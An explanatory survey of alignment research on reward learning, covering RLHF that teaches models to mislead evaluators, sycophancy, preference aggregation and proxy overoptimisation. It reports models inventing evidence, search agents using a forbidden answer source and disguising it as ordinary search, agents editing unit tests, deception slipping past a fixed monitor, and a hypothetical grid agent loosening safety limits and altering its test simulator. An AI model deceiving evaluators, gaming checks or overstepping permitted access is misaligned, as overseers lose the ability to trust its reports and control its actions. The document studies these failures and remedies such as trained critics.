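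Wen and colleagues also examined just the questions that the model got wrong before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65% after, often with high confidence. The trained model supported its answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. The model trained on programming wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed more thorough ones.

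All of this is harder to detect because nobody had asked for it. A method based on a model's internal activity had identified deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on these models.

The tight time limits probably made the effect larger. People with no time limit supplied the correct answers to the reading questions, so the passages contained the evidence for anyone who could read them in full. The experiment is therefore a reasonable model of a busy user, but a pessimistic model of a developer who pays for careful checking. The programmer's training also rewarded a very crude check.

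### When the evaluator already has an opinion

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. Sharma and colleagues found that people in Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimising for such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In later studies, models complied with up to 100% of illogical medical requests and took whichever side of a moral conflict the user presented.

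Vanity is one reason people prefer answers that match their opinions, but people who only want the truth can prefer them too. Suppose a woman asks questions with two possible answers, and her own opinion is right 80% of the time. One assistant always agrees with her. Another answers correctly 95% of the time and contradicts her on 23% of the questions. She can't check the facts, so she assumes an answer has an 80% chance of being right if it matches her opinion and a 20% chance if it doesn't. She therefore estimates that the assistant that always agrees is right 80% of the time and the other 66%.

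Her mistake is not treating the disagreement itself as evidence. When the second assistant contradicts her, it is right 83% of the time. She could use this if she knew how reliable the assistant was, but she would have to learn that from questions whose answers she can check.

Training can make a model agree with users much more often, even when the reward for agreement is only slightly higher. Developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. Under the standard penalty, the best policy multiplies the original odds of one kind of answer over another by exp(d/k), where d is the difference in reward and k is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 10% of cases, the reward model scores agreement 0.2 higher, and k is 0.05. The odds then rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and the model agrees in 86% of cases. *How RLHF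 Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions under which bias in preference data leads to bias in the reward and then to this kind of change in behaviour.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 only partly fits this account. Users could read every flattering answer in full but couldn't foresee the results of impulsive decisions the model had encouraged, which is closer to misprediction.

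### Agents that get credit only for results

Two 2026 studies rewarded models only for results. In one, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, a model argued about cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and was rewarded for persuading a receiver. It found misaligned shortcuts that worked, and the training could also make it worse at recognising invented claims. Two remedies were tested. One described honest strategies in the model's instructions, and the other used 200 of the 1,121 training cases to show it honest examples before reinforcement learning. Both proved brittle while the reward still depended only on success.

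In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use tools. In one task, three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered questions by searching for information. They could also access a source that contained the correct answers, but they weren't allowed to use it. Before training, they used it in less than 1% of cases. After training that rewarded only the final answer, they used it in more than 99%. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, they also presented what they had found there as the result of an ordinary search.

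Training on results doesn't always make models more deceptive. In another task, a role-play, the agent played a professional who had made a mistake or was pursuing a hidden goal, and a user asked about it. The same kind of training raised the rate of deception from 88% to 93% in one model but lowered it in the other two, from 81% to 77% and from 69% to 31%. Li and colleagues write that training drove deception to nearly 100% in all tasks, but their figures for the role-play don't support this. The models had a much stronger incentive to use the forbidden source than to deceive in the role-play, because the source led directly to the reward.

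### Helping the evaluator

Researchers have responded to these results mainly by proposing three ways to help evaluators. An AI critic can point out errors in an output, which people can confirm more easily than they can find. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. Decomposition splits a task into parts small enough for people to check.

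Each of these methods would help with some of the failures that Wen and colleagues found. If ten people each read 500 tokens of a 5,000-token passage, together they can establish that a quotation is invented, but they may still miss a flaw in how an argument connects two distant paragraphs. In a debate, an opponent could quote the sentence that a selective argument left out. But training debaters to win also rewards them for being persuasive, and the Old Bailey study shows what that can encourage when no opponent responds.

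A critic that finds many hidden failures may still not find enough to make honesty score better. In the installation example, suppose a critic with access to the full record exposes half of all hidden failures, and the evaluator continues to give 6.7 to the rest. A hidden failure then scores 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 6.7 = 2.85 on average, while an honest one scores 0. To bring that average below 0, the critic would have to expose more than 87% of hidden failures. Alternatively, the evaluator could penalize each exposed failure by more than the harm it does. A score of −7 would be enough if the critic finds half.

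Li and colleagues tested a fully automated version of this idea. A critic reads everything the agent did, describes any deception and cites the evidence. A separate model, the verifier, checks whether the evidence supports the accusation, and each confirmed accusation reduces the agent's reward. The critic gains reward for confirmed accusations and loses reward for false ones, so it keeps learning as the agent changes.

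They prove that such a system can make honesty the agent's best policy under two conditions. The expected penalty must exceed what the agent gains from deception, and the verifier's errors must be small enough that a correct report still scores higher than a wrong one. Suppose a correct all-clear is worth 0 and a false accusation −1. With errors of up to 0.4, the all-clear scores at least −0.4 and the accusation at most −0.6. With errors above 0.5, the accusation can score higher, and the critic may learn to accuse honest agents.

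With the trained critic, use of the forbidden source fell to about zero, and the agents answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without it. Deception in the role-play fell to between 6% and 9%. With critics that didn't learn during training, deception rates were 22% to 97%. When Li and colleagues used a fixed monitor that only gave verdicts, deception in the role-play declined and then rose sharply. Once a single deceptive answer got past the monitor, training reinforced it.

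A critic with 3 billion parameters supervised an 8-billion-parameter agent about as well as an 8-billion-parameter critic did. This matters because people hope to use weaker systems they trust to check stronger ones, although the gap between these two models is small.

The checks on the critic were essential. One of them confirmed that the passages the critic cited appeared in the record. Without it, the verifier accepted about half of all unfounded claims, and the agents went back to using the forbidden source almost every time. Even the complete verifier rejected 9% to 24% of valid accusations, depending on the model it used.

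No human evaluators took part in the training, so the experiments don't show how well people judge with a critic's help. GPT-5.6 Sol measured deception in the role-play, and its verdicts matched human ones in 93% of 480 samples. The critic could read the agent's complete record, which contained the evidence. It wouldn't help with failures that left no trace in that record or that it couldn't recognise.

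Developers may also lack complete records of an agent's work, or the means to have someone read them all. Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap judgements based on partial views with a few expensive ones based on everything. They also suggest letting the evaluator ask the system what happened. That would work only if she could access the system's representation of the world and translate it into terms she understands. Christiano and colleagues described this problem in 2021 as eliciting latent knowledge, and Lang and colleagues still called it unsolved in 2024.

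## What is lost when many people's feedback is merged?

Even an evaluator who could check everything an AI agent did might mislead the system that learns from her, because the system has too little information about her. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this problem of hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's feedback but is missing from the system's training data.

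A reward model usually receives a question and two answers, but no record of who compared them. If annotators want different things, their identity is hidden context, meaning information that affects the judgement but is missing from the model's input. The criterion they used can be hidden in the same way. For its HH-RLHF dataset, Anthropic asked for the more helpful answer in one part and the less harmful one in another, and a reward model trained on both parts has no record of which criterion applied to each comparison. Hidden context also includes unrecorded circumstances, such as the date of a judgement or whether a traveller's employer was paying for her ticket. Siththaranjan and colleagues count random errors as hidden context too, but the other kinds cause more trouble because they can all push judgements in one direction.

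### Counting wins instead of benefits

In Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example, a company trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college, using feedback from its customers. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 when the chatbot leaves the grant out, because the answer is shorter, and 20% lose 10, because they don't find out how they could afford college. The average effect of leaving it out is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. But if everyone picks the answer that is better for them, 80% of comparisons favour leaving the grant out. A standard reward model will score that answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and RLHF will train the chatbot to omit the grant.

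The comparisons would be the same if the low-income students lost 100 instead of 10. Errors can reveal how strongly people feel, but not enough here to change which answer wins most comparisons. If all users are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, high-income users choose the shorter answer, which leaves out the grant, 73% of the time. Low-income users almost never choose it, but it still wins 58% of comparisons.

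Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, the average chance of beating another answer. They assume unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a model that can give each answer any score. The result holds because training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, so an answer with more wins needs a higher score. The count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the 18th century. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the mathematics back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

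Uneven attention can make a reward model rank the wrong answer first even when the majority is right about every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that hidden context can do the same.

| Answer | Value to users | Average value | Average chance of beating another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

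Most users prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, and the averages give the same ranking. The reward model still ranks B first because B beats C so often.

No other way of processing the same comparisons can always recover each answer's average value to users. Suppose one answer is worth 0 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half of users and −1 to the rest, which is 1 on average. If the second answer were instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the rest, its average would be −1. Users would split evenly between the two answers in both cases, so their comparisons can't show which answer is better on average.

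The Borda count matches the averages if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, as an annotator's passing moods might. Income doesn't do this, because it specifically affects what students think of the grant.

Some people may also prefer the Borda count to the average. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, although critics object that this rewards blandness. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

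The result also depends on which answers the developer happens to compare, which is harder to defend. Suppose the chatbot had generated three nearly identical versions of B. A would still win 60% of its comparisons, but each version of B would win only 57.5%, because it would often be compared with the other two and win half of those comparisons, so A would come first. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but the developer has to decide what counts as similar.

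Real reward models also can't score every answer independently, because they have to generalise to answers nobody has compared. Halpern and colleagues present a proof by Ge and colleagues that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the lower-ranked answer.

### Why annotators may misreport

Ranking options by total wins in pairwise comparisons gives annotators a reason to lie. Suppose a college chatbot can leave out a grant, mention it in one line, or explain it on a full page. Of 100 users, 60 have high incomes and prefer the options in that order. The other 40 prefer one line, then the full page, then nothing. If everyone compares all three pairs honestly, the single line wins 140 comparisons, leaving the grant out wins 120, and the full page wins 40.

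Suppose 21 of the high-income users falsely claim to prefer the full page, their least favourite option, to the compromise of a single line. The single line then drops to 119 wins, and their favourite, leaving the grant out, comes first.

People can manipulate some methods designed for diverse preferences by misreporting their own. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this for two methods, including one that tries to maximise benefit for the worst-off annotator. For the other, it proves that a single strategic annotator can, in the worst case, destroy almost all of the achievable benefit. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens. A paid annotator who has no stake in the result and can't see other people's answers has little reason to try it. Users who rate a product they depend on have more reason, especially if they can coordinate.

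### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. In one version, the model learns the mean and spread of a bell curve, and in another it learns a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. Training adjusts the ranges so that scores drawn at random from them reproduce people's choices. A wide range suggests that people judged the answer by different standards, and it may stay wide even as more data comes in.

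Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, using reward models built from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In the original data, a model could often predict from the prompt whether responses had been judged on helpfulness or harmlessness, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

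They then gave the reward models 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. The cautious versions scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. The table also shows how often each model matched human raters' choice of the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
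|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range of scores for each answer didn't help by itself. Both versions did slightly worse than the standard model until they were set to compare answers cautiously, by the low end of each range. One example was a jailbreak prompt for an encyclopedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher mean score than the refusal but also a wider range, so its bottom 1% was lower.

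The ranges also showed that the data mixed two criteria. In the version that predicted a mean and spread, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from helpfulness data alone and 77% for harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for both together. However, the relabelling had made the hidden context stronger than it was in the original data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the new reward models to score existing answers and didn't train a chatbot with them.

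A cautious method lets a small group of annotators block an answer that everyone else finds useful. It also doesn't reliably protect the low-income students, because it still learns only from comparisons, which don't show whether those students lose 10 or 2.

### How much average benefit can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this loss distortion. They divide the highest average benefit that any policy could achieve by the average benefit of the policy that training produces, and take the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users could get, on average, half the benefit that the best policy would give them.

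They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1, is Boltzmann-rational, and makes one comparison. Even with unlimited users, no method can then guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This value rises from 1.08 at β = 1 to 2.07 at β = 4 and 5.0 at β = 10. More reliable choices make the problem worse, because they reveal less about how strongly people feel.

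An example with β = 10 shows where the factor of 5 comes from. Suppose 4.8% of users value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. When A is compared with another answer, the minority almost always chooses A. The majority chooses the other answer only 52.5% of the time, but it is large enough to offset the minority, so every comparison splits evenly. A's average value is 0.048, about five times the 0.0095 average of each other answer, but nothing in the data distinguishes A from the others.

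For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, twice this minimum. If training also has to keep the model close to its original behaviour, as it usually does, the worst case grows exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues prove this by constructing a population in which nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer that the original model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks two other answers the wrong way round, and training can then only shift the model between those two. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether this can happen when the compared answers are typical of the original model.

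Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum distortion with or without this restriction. It skips the reward model and looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the method gives a random mixture of the three.

These bounds also apply to Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models with the same formula. In the worst case, its top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. No one knows how close real populations come to the worst case.

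Some people can gain even when the average falls. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), RLHF harms people who prefer the outcome that is best on average to the one RLHF produces, and it benefits people with the opposite preference. In the student-aid example, 80% of users gain, so a developer who tracked only the share of satisfied users would see the change as an improvement.

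### Who gives the feedback

One response is to collect feedback from a more representative group. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, write that feedback often comes from crowd workers, technology workers and university students, who don't represent the people affected. Better sampling would correct errors about how common each preference is, but it wouldn't keep the grant in the chatbot's answers, because a perfectly representative sample of its users would still be 80% high-income. Leaving the grant out lowers the average benefit whenever more than 1 in 11 users has a low income, but the comparisons favor including it only when more than half do.

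Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied what people disagree about by analysing 1,500 short texts from PRISM, in which people from 75 countries described how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of the texts, and most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. People also disagreed openly about how human-like a model should be and how strict its safety rules should be. Many distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, which a choice between two answers can't express.

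The percentages probably understate how much people agree, because the texts averaged only 40 words and someone who didn't mention privacy may still care about it. All participants were English-speaking crowd workers, and two researchers who coded the same sample agreed only moderately (κ = 0.49). The disagreements about human-likeness and safety rules are stronger evidence that people differ, because participants took opposite sides in their own words.

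### What the remedies need

Researchers have proposed several ways to handle such disagreements, which differ in how much a developer has to know about each person.

| Remedy | Information needed | Result in the student-aid example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record each person's group | A list of groups, and each user's membership during training and use | Each income group gets the answer it prefers | Collecting personal data; small groups require many more comparisons |
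| Personal reward models | Several comparisons from each user | The same, if a user's choices reveal that she needs aid | Little data per user; may reinforce existing views |
| Explicit voting rule | The share of people who prefer each answer in a pair | The chatbot still omits the grant | Ignores how much people gain or lose |

If the chatbot knows each student's income group, it can mention the grant only to low-income students. This raises the average benefit by 0.8, whereas telling everyone lowers it by 1.2. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends this idea to overlapping groups. Training a separate policy for every combination of 20 groups could require more than a million policies. The paper's method keeps one candidate policy per group and mixes the candidates of the groups a user belongs to.

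With enough comparisons, this method guarantees every group the same minimum distortion that Nash learning guarantees only for the whole population. If the members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, their distortion approaches 1, the value at which nothing is lost. Precision depends on the number of comparisons from each group. To be as precise for a group that makes up 1% of users as for the whole population, a developer needs about 100 times as many comparisons in total.

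Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, grouped by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They simulated one comparison per person and used the ratings to measure benefit. For the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Choosing coffees at random gave 1.12, so following the overall preference for everyone left some group worse off than chance did. The method's improvement over chance is small, and the researchers chose the groups after looking at part of the data. Grouping by income would also do little for students who don't want to disclose their income.

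Personal reward models treat each user as having her own reward function. No user makes enough comparisons to train a separate model from scratch, so the methods Halpern and colleagues describe assume that everyone's preferences are a mixture of a few shared components. A handful of comparisons is then enough to estimate a user's mixture. If those comparisons have nothing to do with money, the model can predict whether the user needs aid only from what people with similar tastes wanted. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Personalisation also can't settle what an assistant should refuse to do for anyone, so some researchers want to allow it only within limits set by a community.

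A less demanding option is to record which comparisons came from the same person, without identifying the person. If two answers split people evenly, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer each answer. A developer can distinguish these cases by asking the same person twice, but not from one comparison per person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. The developer also has to use a method that takes into account which comparisons are linked. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF and Nash learning don't, so recording the links doesn't improve their worst case.

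Voting rules need no information about individuals. The Copeland rule, for example, ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority. Both this rule and Nash learning would put A first in the table of three answers. But with only two options, both follow the majority, so they would leave the grant out, as 80% of students prefer.

### A technical or a political choice

When annotators are trying to answer the same question, merging their feedback is mostly a technical matter. For example, if they are judging which of two proofs is correct, disagreement is a sign of error, and a reward model is a reasonable way to pool their judgements. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the standard approach has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. The results on distortion are also technical. They show that, if the goal is a high average benefit, Nash learning has a better worst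 case than RLHF, whatever users want.

Halpern and colleagues argue that when people's values differ, fitting a single score settles the conflict between them but hides how it was settled. They note that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, treating the minority's votes as noise. This changes the rule from Borda to Copeland, so the winner in the table of three answers would change from B to A. The step affects which users get what they want, though an engineer may think of it as cleaning the data. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale likewise conclude that the technical and moral problems of alignment depend on each other.

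People can dispute whether a high average is the right goal. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Knowing what each rule for merging feedback does doesn't tell engineers which goal to pursue. They may also limit the choice unintentionally, because a developer who saves money by collecting one unlabelled comparison per person won't have the data to pursue the more equal outcome.

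## What goes wrong when something people value is left out?

An objective can leave out something that everyone agrees is valuable. The agent that bought a traveller the cheapest ticket ignored her waiting time, but the harm was limited because it had only two tickets to choose from. An agent that can change more of her life has more opportunities to trade away what its objective leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when such trades leave a person worse off.

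### Why optimisation drains the omitted attributes

In one model of this problem, the value of a state of the world depends on several attributes and increases with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum possible level. A person gives a robot a proxy for this value that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

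Suppose an agent divides 10 hours of a traveller's free day between sightseeing and rest. She values *a* hours of sightseeing and *b* hours of rest at ln *a* + ln *b*, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. The agent's proxy counts only sightseeing. The agent starts with a plan that is mostly rest and gradually moves time to sightseeing.

| Sightseeing (hours) | Rest (hours) | Value to the traveller |
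|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The agent improves her day by moving the first four hours, then undoes the improvement by moving the next four. After that, the value of her day falls without limit while the proxy rises by less than one more hour. The proxy gives the agent no reason to stop at five hours.

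Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles on a final state, that state has every omitted attribute at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could slightly lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts. That would increase the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final.

Reducing the omitted attributes isn't always harmful. If an hour of sightseeing were always worth twice as much to the traveller as an hour of rest, her best day would contain no rest, and optimizing the incomplete proxy would produce that day. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add two conditions. The first is that any change to the world, if taken far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable. This holds in the table because each hour of rest is worth more when she has fewer of them. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough to leave the person worse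 off than at the start. If the traveller's hotel guarantees her two hours of rest, the agent has to stop at 8 hours of sightseeing and 2 of rest, which is worth 2.77, more than the plan it started with. The agent makes her day worse only if the guaranteed minimum is less than one hour.

Under the first condition, the robot will push the value below any given level, however bad, if the minimum is low enough. This is true however the robot searches and whichever attributes the proxy includes, as long as it omits at least one.

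The paper's main example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The proxy includes only the first two, because they are easier to measure. Users have limited attention, so the example caps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. The best result is 5 of each, or 20 in total. Optimising the proxy leads to about 7.1 of each of the first two and none of the others, or 14.1 in total. If the platform started with a healthy community and diverse content, for a total of 17, the system would first raise the total and then bring it below where it started. The same happens with any other pair of attributes in the proxy.

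### Other ways for a proxy to be wrong

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that the first condition doesn't guarantee harm by itself, as the hotel's two hours of rest show. Neth also argues that the condition excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, though a proxy can surely do harm there too. A more modest claim avoids both objections. If the best achievable state has more than the minimum of some omitted attribute, a robot that drives every omitted attribute to its minimum can't reach that state.

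Neth also points out that proxies can have errors other than omission. A proxy can include every attribute but combine them too simply, for example by adding them up unweighted because nobody knows the right weights. It can also measure something that people don't value at all but that usually accompanies what they do value. For example, the number of museum tickets might go along with an enjoyable day.

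*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies a wider range of proxies. In its model, researchers train an agent until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, and then let it optimise the world. A proxy is catastrophic if optimising it pushes expected human value down to the lowest possible level as the agent's power grows without limit, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation.

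Their simplest test applies to a world with a finite number of states, |X|, each with a value between 0 and 1. The agent passes if it disagrees with people about at most a share β of the states. If people give no state a value of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when β ≥ 1/|X|. The test then allows at least one disagreement, and the agent could use it to give the worst state a value of 1.

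In one example, an agent controls two switches on a railway, and each switch can send a train straight or make it turn. People want both trains to go straight. If both trains turn, they crash.

| What the trains do | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

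The agent agrees with people about three of the four states, so it passes any test that tolerates 25% disagreement, and then it causes the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million states, and the test would have to rule out disagreement about even one of them. If people consider some states perfect, the agent must also get all of those wrong to cause the crash, so the test can tolerate more disagreement. In a continuous world, no test of this kind is strict enough, because the agent's values can always have a spike over the worst state that is too narrow for the test to rule out.

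Cross and colleagues also assume that the agent values every attribute people care about, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's designers failed to achieve. The agent will then end up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. But at least one proxy that includes every attribute leads to the worst state on that frontier. An agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

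The traveller's agent could fail in the same way. Suppose its proxy is a + 0.9b, which gives rest almost as much weight as sightseeing but ignores that each extra hour of either adds less. Moving an hour from rest to sightseeing always raises the proxy by 0.1, so the agent leaves no time for rest. The proxy 0.6 ln a + 0.4 ln b has less accurate weights, but it accounts for the shrinking value of extra hours. An agent using it chooses 6 hours of sightseeing and 4 of rest, worth 3.18, which is nearly as good as the best day.

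### How much depends on the worst case

These results show that a catastrophic proxy could pass the test, but not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the proxy in their proof for continuous worlds as not particularly natural. An agent that had learned to avoid railway delays would probably have learned something about crashes too. Cross and colleagues would like to calculate the probability of a catastrophic proxy by assuming that training favours simple functions, but the answer depends on the choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann met the same difficulty when they applied Occam's razor.

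Rare errors in a proxy for human preferences matter more than their frequency suggests, because an optimiser selects for them. Suppose an agent can choose among a million plans, and its proxy scores all of them correctly except 100 harmful ones, which it ranks highest. A random choice would be harmful once in 10,000 times, but an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan would always choose a harmful one.

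The average value to people also depends on how strongly the agent optimises. If the railway agent chose Boltzmann-rationally by its own values, that average would be 0.50 at β = 0, 0.49 at β = 1, 0.26 at β = 10 and about 0.01 at β = 50. Here β is again the reliability of the agent's choices, not the tolerance of the test. The definition of a catastrophic proxy covers only the limit of increasing optimisation.

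Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make a fixed objective safe. They consider objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them, and prove that

information needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far acceptable performance is above what the agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary objective. The division by p is there because most of the safe outcomes a designer could describe will turn out to be unattainable, and the designer therefore has to describe roughly 1/p of them.

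Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes to describe and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula can also give a bound of only 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, if acceptable performance is 0.5, an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, and p is one in a million. The bound becomes prohibitive only if p is much smaller or good outcomes are extraordinarily rare, and nobody has measured either for a real agent.

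The proof also assumes that what people value is independent of what the agent can achieve, and that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But a reward model is useful because it generalises from one answer to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that a designer might still have to describe a huge number of groups.

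### Overoptimisation in practice

People noticed the problem long before they built AI systems. Hadfield-Menell cites Steven Kerr's 1975 essay on the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another, as when universities reward grades and students cheat. Charles Goodhart and Donald Campbell observed similar effects in public policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities, gave what researchers now call Goodhart's law its usual wording: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Hadfield-Menell adds that overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data by learning its noise but does badly on new data, is also a form of overoptimisation.

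In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimisation in GPT-3-family language models. Neth compares their curves to those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, where true value first rises with the proxy and then falls. The study is an important historical result, but its numbers come from models several generations old.

More recent evidence includes cases of agents exploiting a gap in their objective. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini in which agents modified unit tests, small programs that check whether code works, to improve their benchmark scores. Cross and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues as evidence that such behaviour can occur even when an aligned model supervises the agent. The search agents that learned to use a forbidden source of answers are another example.

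None of these cases shows value falling without limit. Marklund and colleagues write that most known examples are benign and that designers can usually correct the objective once they see what happened. They worry about more consequential settings. In their hypothetical example, an agent maintains an electricity grid's software, and its objective rewards fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator the operator uses to test its code.

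### Means mistaken for ends

An objective can also include something people want only because of what it leads to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she would rather have ice cream but chose vegetables for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

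They show that even a slight confusion of this sort can lead to the worst possible behaviour. One of their examples is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients practise resisting a compulsion, such as washing their hands, first for a minute and then for longer. Suppose each day of practice causes 1 unit of discomfort and a cure is worth 50 units. To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that after one day of practice, the therapist can cure the patient the next day by moving on to the harder exercise. After a cure, the therapist waits 100 days on average for the next patient. Curing every patient then gives a net benefit of 49 units every 102 days, or 0.48 a day.

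Now suppose the learned reward for a day of practice is 0.5 instead of −1, an error equal to 3% of the value of a cure. Under this learned reward, curing patients earns 50.5 in 102 days, or 0.495 a day, while repeating the one-minute exercise with the same patient forever earns 0.5 a day. A therapist who maximizes the learned reward therefore never cures anyone, and the true average is −1 a day. The example has both features that Marklund and colleagues identify as dangerous. The real goal is valuable but the agent can't reach it often, and the agent can repeat a step towards it as often as it chooses.

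Comparisons can easily produce such a reward. Someone comparing two short clips of therapy will prefer the one where the patient is making progress, because she expects a cure to follow. Marklund and colleagues study a system that assumes she counts only the immediate rewards. They prove that if she compares single steps from the same situation and also considers what each will lead to, the system learns the whole future value of a state as if it were an immediate reward. Unlike potential shaping, this reward subtracts nothing when the agent leaves the state, so the agent can collect it repeatedly.

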